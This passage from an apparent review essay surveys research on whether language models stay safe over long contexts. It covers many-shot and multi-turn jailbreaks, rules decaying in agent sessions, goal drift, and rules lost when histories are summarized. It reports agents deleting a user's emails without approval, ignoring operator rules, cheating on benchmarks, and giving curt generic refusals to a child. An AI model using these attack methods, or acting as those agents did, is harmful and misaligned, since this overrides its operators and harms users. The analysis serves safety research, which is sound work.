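| Meaningless dummy text | 47.3% | 29.3% | 95.3% | 18.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length is the main factor. Length clearly plays some part, since the 70B model complied almost every time even when the context window was filled with dummy text. Filling the window with 2,048 short harmful examples instead of 128 long ones also made little difference to that model.

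But length alone doesn't explain the rates in the table. At 128,000 tokens, the 70B model's rate ranged from 14.7% to 95.3% depending on the text. Most rates were also lower at 64,000 tokens than at 2,000, then jumped near the limit of the context window, where models may process text less reliably. Which filler was dangerous also differed between the two models. Every prompt in this comparison began with the hostile instruction, so the comparison measures how filler changes the effect of an attack and doesn't test whether harmless text weakens safety by itself.

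Even harmless exchanges show an assistant that answers every question, which may be enough to weaken safety behavior. But essays don't show this, and 8,000 tokens of them still raised the 70B model's rate to 91.3%, so that pattern can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning also seems to have changed which kind of example is more dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples before fine-tuning and to harmless ones afterwards. This is roughly what would happen if Meta's training covered prompts full of bad behavior but not prompts full of ordinary questions. The fine-tuned model may also be more likely to refuse a final request when everything before it was harmful.

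*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless text that contained no hostile instruction. The researchers took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and followed each with a long passage that a language model had written about the request's keywords. The passage contained no answer to the request. A classifier counted an attack as successful only if the reply carried out the request.

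| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | With harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Harmless text raised the attack success rate in three of the four models. Mistral also refused less often as the text grew, but it became worse at carrying out the requests. Long contexts can impair a model's abilities as well as its safety. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that performance on agent tasks fell to almost nothing beyond about 100,000 tokens of padding. A low attack success rate in a very long context may therefore reflect lost ability rather than safety.

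Two tests by Shah and colleagues suggest that the effect of a long context depends on what the added text contains and where the request appears, although they call context length itself a primary driver of the decline. Unrelated web-page code had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B than related text of the same length. With total length fixed at 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came before the harmless text. In Llama, its success fell steadily as the request moved toward the end.

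Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training usually shows a refusal directly after a harmful request, so a model has had little practice refusing when thousands of tokens separate the two. This is a version of the sparse-supervision hypothesis in which the distance that matters is from the request to the reply, not from the start of the context. It fits the results on position but explains the weaker effect of unrelated text less well, since that text creates the same gap. They did not train a model on such gaps to see whether the weakness disappears. They also suggest that a model gives more weight to nearby text when it writes, which could weaken a distant request's influence on refusal even with plenty of training.

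Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in these many-shot experiments, and the closest recent evidence comes from long prompts without examples of bad behavior. As a control for their work on implied aims, Fu and colleagues placed an openly harmful request inside up to 64,000 tokens of other text and tested 15 models. The average rate of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout. At the greatest length, 14 of the models were still above 90%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then to 55% as the text grew longer.

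## Conversations with a persistent adversary

The attacker writes the whole conversation in a many-shot prompt, but in a real conversation the model writes its own replies, and the user can read each one before deciding what to ask next. An unsafe reply late in a real conversation may therefore occur because the model has become easier to persuade or because the user has learned how to persuade it.

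### Fifty-one replies to one request

Salmani and Lewis tested conversations much longer than those in most safety benchmarks. They used three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice such as doses and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and was told to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a Meta safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe, and the conversation continued whatever the label.

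For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message from both speakers up to depth 11, which gave 2,048 paths, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For long ones, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request to depth 101. Depth counts both speakers' messages, so the short conversations end at the sixth reply and the long ones at the fifty-first. The table gives the share of replies labeled safe.

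| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, at least two-thirds of the decline over 51 replies had happened by the sixth. This pattern doesn't fit well with a model that fails at a constant rate and never recovers. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, such a model would have to lose about 13% of its remaining safe conversations with each reply to fall from 90% safe at the first reply to 46% at the sixth. At that rate, only about 0.1% of replies would be safe by the fifty-first, but 28% were. Either the models often returned to safe replies after a failure, or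 conversations that had stayed safe until then became less likely to fail. The safe rates alone don't show which happened.

Salmani and Lewis also checked whether the simulated user had become more aggressive. Llama Guard labeled the user's messages too, and the share labeled safe generally rose as the conversations went on. After depth 30 to 40, that share was often near or above half, while the replies kept getting worse. If a reply's safety depended only on the message before it, the replies should have improved. Something earlier in the conversation therefore probably matters, such as a partial concession or an unsafe reply that the model goes on to imitate.

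However, a message can look harmless and still serve a harmful aim. For example, a user who already has half of a harmful answer only needs to ask the model to continue. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the labels measure how harmful a message looks to the classifier, not how well it works on the model. They do not claim that length alone causes the decline, because the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies accumulate as the number of turns grows.

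Classifier errors are another source of doubt. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports a human check of labels from an earlier version of Llama Guard. The classifier had flagged as harmful 60.0% of the harmless replies from a 7B DeepSeek model and 55.6% of those from Qwen3-8B, but only 2.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. A constant error rate would make a model look less safe at every depth without producing a decline. But if the classifier flags more harmless replies when the conversation contains many harmful requests, some of the measured decline is due to classifier error.

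The conversations also cover only two requests. With 2,500 conversations per row, the results show fairly precisely how three models respond to persistence about these two subjects, but not how common such a decline is across harmful requests in general.

### Follow-ups written in advance

An experimenter can write all the user's messages in advance so that they don't adapt to the model's replies. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripts of three messages each, for a total of 4,000 conversations. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a worsening wound infection, says they intend to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. The two follow-ups seek the same help in different words, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe.

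GPT-4o labeled replies unsafe if they gave usable help with the plan, even if they also included a warning. It used a middle category for partial disclosures. Its labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94.3% of 1,200 sampled replies. The last column below covers only conversations in which the first reply was fully safe.

| Model | Unsafe first replies | Unsafe second replies | Unsafe third replies | Any unsafe reply | Unsafe later, after a safe first reply |
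|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
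| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| All models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 61.4% |

Every model did worse on the second reply than on the first, but most then improved, so safety did not decline steadily with each turn. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a fully safe third reply. A first failure was also less likely at the third reply than at the second.

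The share of unsafe replies varied widely with the wording of the follow-up. Among conversations with a safe first reply, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe when the user framed the request as a comparison with other people, and 75.5% were unsafe when the question sounded educational. Only 21.5% were unsafe when the user asked about getting something from a pharmacy. These were all second replies, so the number of turns can't explain the gap. But Jamil and Schmitt did not assign the types of follow-up to scenarios at random, so the gap may not be due to wording alone.

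A question about what doctors usually prescribe is harmless in most conversations, but it is risky here because of the intention the user declared one or two messages earlier. Jamil and Schmitt suggest that the models gave too little weight to that intention, though their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Safety examples with a single exchange, like those in the Tülu and Olmo recipes, never require a model to connect a harmless-looking question to an earlier message, so missing training could contribute to these failures. But the models may lack practice in keeping track of a user's intention, which training on openly harmful requests at the second or third turn might not provide.

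Some of the same model families performed differently on a Japanese benchmark. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations, with harmful requests based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. On a ten-point safety scale, the median score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8.0 and 9.0.

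The fall in the median is weak evidence about the effect of conversation length, because the requests also became more harmful. In the benchmark's sample conversation, the user opens with a harmless academic question, which a model can answer and still score 10, and ends with an explicitly harmful request. This escalation may also explain why the Claude and GPT models looked so stable. A model can refuse an openly harmful third message based on that message alone, but the follow-ups in *TAF-MED* require it to take earlier messages into account. This explanation is tentative because the benchmarks also differ in language, scoring and model versions.

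Models with extra medical training did worst in Liu and colleagues' tests, and some scored below 4.0 by the third turn. Two of them, the II-Medical models, started as ordinary Qwen3 models. The medical training lowered the average safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 in the 8B model and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the 32B model. Later training on another subject can thus weaken safety in a conversation, as it can in the first reply.

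Safety also declined unevenly in models that read images. *SafeMT* (2025) compared single prompts with dialogues of two to eight turns and found that longer dialogues generally produced more harmful replies. But the same request could succeed in two-turn and eight-turn dialogues and fail in those with four or six turns. In several models, harmful replies already increased greatly between a single prompt and two turns.

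### What a firm first refusal predicts

Single-turn tests partly predict how safe a model will be over a conversation, but the prediction fails for some models. In *TAF-MED*, models with more unsafe first replies also tended to abandon their safe replies more often (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings). Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini but later abandoned nearly all of its safe ones. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.73 between single-turn and multi-turn scores. GLM-4-32B came sixth on the single-turn test but first on the multi-turn test, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth.

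In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a hard refusal at the start gives no lasting safety advantage. Their simulated users, unlike adversaries, had innocent purposes, but each opened with a request that looked harmful, such as asking how to impersonate a public figure online. In most of the 5,970 conversations, the user later explained the purpose. Another model scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and each conversation was given its highest reply score.

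The researchers grouped the conversations by how much of the information the user wanted was in the first reply. When the user explained the purpose, conversations that opened with a flat refusal ended with about the same average harm score as those that opened with a mostly complete answer. All the groups ended with average scores between 3.0 and 3.3.

This does not quite establish the claim. The groups reflect how helpful the first reply was, and a helpful reply can still be safe. When Zheng and colleagues used the first reply's safety score instead, it predicted the score for the whole conversation, with a coefficient of 0.56. Some of that link is automatic, because the conversation's score is the worst score among its replies, including the first. For the same reason, further turns can raise a conversation's harm score but never lower it.

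The comparison between models is more convincing, because both had the same opportunities to fail. Before the user explained the purpose of a request, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a seriously harmful reply (a score of 4 or more) to 7.9% of requests and Qwen3-Next-80B to 9.4%. By the end of conversations in which the user explained it, the figures were 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. A single-turn test would have missed this large difference.

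Models can also abandon a refusal when the request is harmless. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models that had correctly declined to choose an answer to a medical question would keep declining as a user suggested one wrong answer after another. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B declined correctly 60% to 70% of the time when asked once. On difficult real-world cases, the rate of declining through every suggestion fell below chance. Larger models were better at defending a correct answer but did badly at defending a decision not to answer.

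That measure counts one lapse as permanent, so it too can only get worse with more turns. But the comparison between defending an answer and defending an abstention applies the same kind of pressure to both. The difference suggests that declining is particularly hard to maintain in a conversation, and that a general tendency to give users some answer may explain part of what looks like a weakness in safety training.

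### A decline toward more refusals

Long conversations do not always push models toward harmful answers. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), a language model played a child aged 7 to 11 and asked five questions in a row, often drawing the assistant gradually toward an explanation unsuitable for a child. A judge scored each reply on safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support, moral guidance, and boundaries.

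Scores fell over the five turns in several models, most steeply in two Llama models (with 3 and 70 billion parameters) and the smaller versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They fell mainly because the models, especially the Llama models, gave more generic refusals and less emotional support as the conversation went on. Harmful content did not generally increase. Stronger models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Mini and Gemma-4-31B, were much more stable.

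Some of the disagreement with Salmani and Lewis comes from what each study counts as failure. Llama Guard would label a curt refusal safe, whereas Arif and colleagues' judge would mark it down for leaving a frightened child without help. A shift toward curt refusals could therefore improve one score and lower the other. Even so, if models generally lost restraint with each turn, harmful content should have increased in the children's conversations, and it didn't.

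Models may tend to continue as they began, across replies as well as within one, which would fit both results. A model that has made a concession may then make more, and one that has refused may keep refusing. Arif and colleagues did not test this explanation. The difference may also come from the simulated users, because Arif and colleagues' simulated child pursued a curious child's goals, while Salmani and Lewis's user was told to be adversarial.

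Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow their decline. An instruction can evidently improve replies throughout a conversation even if they still get worse as it goes on.

### More attempts and more information

A user who sends 51 messages in one conversation has 51 chances to get a harmful reply and can learn from each refusal. Sending each message in a new chat would give the user as many chances, so finding more failures in a long conversation does not by itself show that the model becomes less safe as the conversation continues.

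This objection applies most directly to measures that count any failure in a conversation, such as the 71.6% in *TAF-MED*. But repetition alone can't produce that figure. Jamil and Schmitt turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it, so asking the opening question three times would mostly have brought back the same reply. Even with fresh sampling, three attempts at an average failure rate of 26.4% would yield at least one unsafe reply in at most

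1 − (1 − 0.264)³ ≈ 60%

of cases, and in fewer if the failures were concentrated in certain scenarios. The 63.0% rate for the second reply is stronger evidence still, because it describes one reply and not the best of several attempts. The new wording or the conversation so far must have made a difference.

The objection is harder to dismiss for Salmani and Lewis. They also report the share of single replies that are safe, but if one unsafe reply leads to others, that share can fall simply because the adversary has made more attempts. The same happened with the hypothetical agent that had a constant 2% risk and lasting failures.

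Song and colleagues measured how much repeating a conversation raises attack success when its length stays the same. They ran identical conversations of two to six turns up to ten times each. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 68.2% of the conversations succeeded in a single run and 93.8% in at least one of ten. Llama Guard classified the outcomes, and its labels for this model agreed with human judgments 92.6% of the time. The single-run rate is high partly because the benchmark kept conversations that had already worked on other models, but the gain of more than 25 percentage points came entirely from repetition.

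Attack methods also differ in how much they rely on repeated attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) compared five automated methods on 159 harmful requests. Each method first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with a limit of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the tighter limits cut one method's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and another's from 56.6% to 31.8%. A third method, which steers the conversation gradually, stayed at about 24%.

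Much of the success that some studies attribute to conversation therefore comes from searching through many conversations. The gradual method did as well with ten exchanges as with fifty, which suggests that search does not explain all of it. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. One method succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time according to its own judge, but 17.6% of the time when Zhang, Wei and colleagues required three judges to agree.

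When attempts were limited and all three judges agreed, two methods did better than the rest against every target. Both use the model's latest reply to write each message, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The methods also differ in other ways, but when the researchers swapped individual components, changing how a method wrote its messages affected success more than changing its rules for retrying. An adversary may therefore gain more from what it learns during a conversation than from the extra attempts.

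In some of the conversations in *Useless but Safe?*, innocent users never explained their purpose. They only pushed back, rephrased the request or made filler remarks such as "I see". The average harm score rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points in these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points when users explained their purpose. Explaining produced the larger rise in all 14 models. Pushing back made the replies less useful without making them safer. Persistence alone therefore had some effect, at least on a score that can only rise, but new information had a larger one.

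Both the model and the adversary gain new information during a conversation. A user's stated purpose changes what a reasonable reply would be, and a model that ignored it would serve honest users poorly. Developers therefore want some of the change in a model's replies across turns. The change becomes a safety failure when the model believes a false explanation, or when it gives more dangerous detail than a true explanation calls for.

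An experimenter could separate these effects from depth by giving Salmani and Lewis's simulated user 51 fresh chats instead of one long one, and letting it keep notes on every reply. The simulated user would have the same number of attempts and the same chance to learn, but the model would start each chat with no history. Any remaining difference between the two setups would come from the conversation in the model's context.

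Song and colleagues compared conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. But a different attack generator wrote the single prompts, so the conversations may simply have been better attacks. The largest reported gain, 44.8 percentage points with six turns, comes from the five categories in which single prompts had done worst. Choosing categories that way favors a large gain, because some will have scored low partly by chance.

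## Standing rules in long agent sessions

An operator can give an agent a rule once, near the start of a session, and expect the agent to follow it until the end, such as to leave a certain folder alone or to ask before sending an email. Such a rule exists only in the context, whereas a trained refusal comes from the model's weights. If agents break these rules more often as sessions lengthen, even when nobody is attacking them, then something other than sparse safety training can weaken behavior later in a session.

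### Eight rules in a policy file

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested rules that safety training does not cover. In 4,416 scripted trials, 12 models helped to debug a web application. At turn 2, the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules. Three rules required every reply to open with the label "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with an audit tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Most later turns only told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule by matching text. Nearly every combination of model, condition and turn had about 30 trials.

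The experiment had three arms. In the control arm, the model had only the three tools it needed. The dilution arm added descriptions of 20 cloud-management tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The padding arm instead added 20 monitoring tools, with descriptions of similar length and structure but no cloud-management content, to test whether length alone mattered. The padding arm included only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

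Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four models. The table shows the share of reports that followed each rule, in the control arm unless marked otherwise.

| Turn | Mistral Large 3, incident number | Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | Mistral Large 3, no bullet points (dilution arm) | Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
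| 5 | 100% | 73% | 50% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 43% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% | 33% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number and the "STATUS:" label. Qwen 3.5's compliance fell similarly. Nemotron's compliance fell by turn 10 and then varied without a clear trend. Gemma 4 31B's compliance hardly fell, with two violations in the dilution arm and none in the control arm.

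The results for individual rules support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay with depth and requirements persist. In all four models, compliance with the bans on headers, the first person and "however" never fell below 87%, and the ban on code blocks weakened substantially only in Mistral. Most of the decline therefore comes from one rule, the ban on bullet points. Qwen also broke a requirement, leaving out the closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Models writing an incident report are far more likely to use bullet points than the word "however", so a rule may be fragile because it opposes a strong habit, whether it is a prohibition or a requirement.

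For the other eight models, Gamage gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. In the control arm, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4, but fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its failures cannot be due to depth.

### Tokens, turns and attention

In a regression over 4,004 trials, failure became more likely as the number of tokens in the context grew (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while turn number had no detectable effect (p = 0.78). This suggests that a session's length in tokens matters more than its number of turns. However, tokens and turns rise together within each arm, so the regression can separate their effects mainly because of the dilution arm, which adds thousands of tokens of tool descriptions without adding turns. The apparent effect of tokens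 may therefore come from something about those descriptions other than their length.

Padding of similar length caused none of the extra failures seen in Llama's dilution arm and 38% of those in Gemini's. Gamage attributes the rest to the content of the cloud-management tools. The extra failures were modest, about 7 percentage points in Llama and 13 in Gemini. Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, so the padding results can't be used to explain Mistral's decline.

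Mistral's results give little support to token volume as the cause of the decline. The additional tool descriptions lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 onward, compliance was the same or slightly higher with them. With 30 trials per cell, these comparisons are rough, but 10,000 extra tokens should have had a visible effect if token volume were the cause.

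Gamage infers from the pattern of failures that the policy file receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows, until the file can no longer override the model's habits. Gamage did not measure attention weights, which the commercial interfaces don't reveal.

The main alternative explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. A reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example of following that rule to copy. A reply without bullet points leaves no such visible example, while a reply with them gives the model a violation to copy. Gamage acknowledges this possibility but considers it an incomplete explanation, because the model did not reliably include some required items in early turns. To separate the explanations, Gamage proposes replacing all the earlier replies with perfect ones and testing the model at the same depth, but did not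 run this test.

How the model received the rules may also matter. Gamage describes them as instructions in the system prompt (the operator's text at the start of the context), but the model read them in a file that a tool returned. Developers train some models to be wary of instructions in tool results, so rules in a real system prompt might last longer.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a model can follow a rule less reliably as a session gets longer, even though safety training never covered that rule. Sparse safety training is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure. A broader version of the hypothesis could still apply, because training on following instructions may also concentrate on short contexts. The result is weaker evidence about trained refusals, because a model has to retrieve the bullet-point rule from its context but can recognize and refuse a harmful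 request without having read any rule.

### Agents that drift from their goal

A goal is also a standing instruction, and an agent can gradually stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told an agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and no investment served both goals. Over 30 steps, the agent received news and emails favoring the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal than it did without this pressure.

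The four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents had more trouble in another test, where they pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet always resumed buying the right stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents more often failed to sell the stocks they already held.

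To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt explained little of it, at least when the text in between was so easy to ignore. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the behavior in their history, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

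Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any recent model it tested. When these models took over a session in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and usually increased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

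All of these takeovers continued a single drifted session, so its details may have influenced the results. The setting also mattered, since most models recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients first. Some of the apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that its budget included the stocks it already held.

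Menon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model follows its history or its current instructions. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then, without announcing it, changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. For some models, then, 15 steps of earlier behavior outweighed the current instruction. The researchers kept up pressure against whichever goal was active, so the history may not have been the only influence.

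### Rules that oppose trained values

Whether a standing rule lasts also depends on how well it agrees with what the model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in random order, under a rule that favored one value over another. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. In some runs, the code contained comments that argued against the rule.

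When the comments stressed security, GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Under the opposite rule, which required the security check, it rarely broke the rule in response to comments about speed. Across the study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes abandoned a privacy rule under pressure.

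The order was random, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase. But the comments accumulated along with the steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of repeated persuasion. GPT-5 mini became less obedient to the operator as it worked, but its code became more secure. Counting every broken rule as a loss of trained safety would therefore get the direction of the change wrong in this case.

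### Rules lost in summaries

When a session approaches the model's context limit, agent software commonly has a model summarize the history, then deletes the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent no longer has access to it, even if the model is good at following instructions given much earlier.

In February 2026, an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta (Goldman 2026, Fortune). She had asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

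Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 simulated sessions with gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the rule. The user's message to continue came only after the summary, so it may also have contributed to the change.

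The same study placed 15 kinds of rule at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens or more, then had several systems compress the histories into summaries. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Many more survived in short histories, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. So here too, more rules are lost as the history gets longer, but the loss happens when the systems write the summaries.

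*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their history is summarized. Seven models handled nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule while the full history was visible. After the history was summarized once, the violation rate was 30%. The rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when the summary kept it. Chen forced the summaries to be short, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

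The difference between kinds of rules is more relevant to safety training. Violations of company rules that a model could not have known in advance, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points. When a summary omits a safety norm, a model can still draw on its training, but it cannot recover a company's spending limit that way. This is a strong reason not to treat the loss of standing rules as evidence that trained refusals also disappear.

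Current frontier models also lose rules this way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarizer was instructed to include lasting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may be because the GPT models, which lost more rules, also summarized often and so made up more of the later summaries.

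Agents in these runs had begun cheating before the first summary, so the rules missing from the summaries cannot explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries lost 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone, 35.9% of those about how to work, and only 6.2% of those describing features to build. As in Gamage's experiment, prohibitions did worse than requirements, but the reason may not be attention over a long context. The agent needs the feature descriptions to continue, and it can often recover them from its files, but it can finish the work without the instructions about what to leave alone.

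### Repeating the rules

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls below 50%, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage says this restores compliance but reports no trial of it. A 50% threshold would also be far too low for, say, a rule against revealing passwords. In the dilution arm, Qwen was already following the bullet-point rule only 10% of the time at turn 5, three turns after reading it.

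Better evidence supports restoring rules after compaction. Chen inserted the exact rule after every summary, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to 0% in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so they were not refusing everything. Keeping a rule in a system prompt that the software never summarizes worked equally well.

In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule in the first message after the summary reduced unauthorized deletions from 30 sessions to 13. Repeating the rule may have helped less because the summary sometimes described the task as deleting emails, which contradicted the rule. Wang and colleagues did better on their broader test by having a small model collect rules from the user's messages and add the list to each summary. Agents then chose the action that followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, compared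 with about 54% without the list, which is close to chance on a question with two options.

These experiments restore rules that a summary may have removed, so they don't show whether repeating a rule helps when the original is still in the context, along with many replies that break it. The warnings that protected Claude 2.0 after 205 bad examples suggest that a reminder can work then, but they concerned requests the model was already trained to refuse. Repeating the bullet-point rule just before Mistral's report at turn 25 would test a rule that the model has no such training to follow. If compliance stayed near 20%, distance from the rule could not be the main problem, and imitation of earlier replies would be a likelier explanation.

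## Refusals by agents in long contexts and long tasks

Trained refusals don't depend on an instruction in the context, so they might last longer than an operator's rules in a long session. Researchers have tested whether refusals last by adding text to an agent's context, spreading a harmful task over many messages, and letting an agent carry notes from one task to the next.

### Harmful tasks with added text

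AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, that agents attempt with simulated tools. *When Refusals Fail* added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to these tasks. So that difficulty wouldn't hide the effect of length, the researchers used the easiest version of each task, which has step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to call. In the main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the task description.

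As padding was added, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding, nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it, and fewer than that with 800,000. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section says the rate halved, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this test. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dipped slightly, then jumped as the padding approached the limit of its context window.

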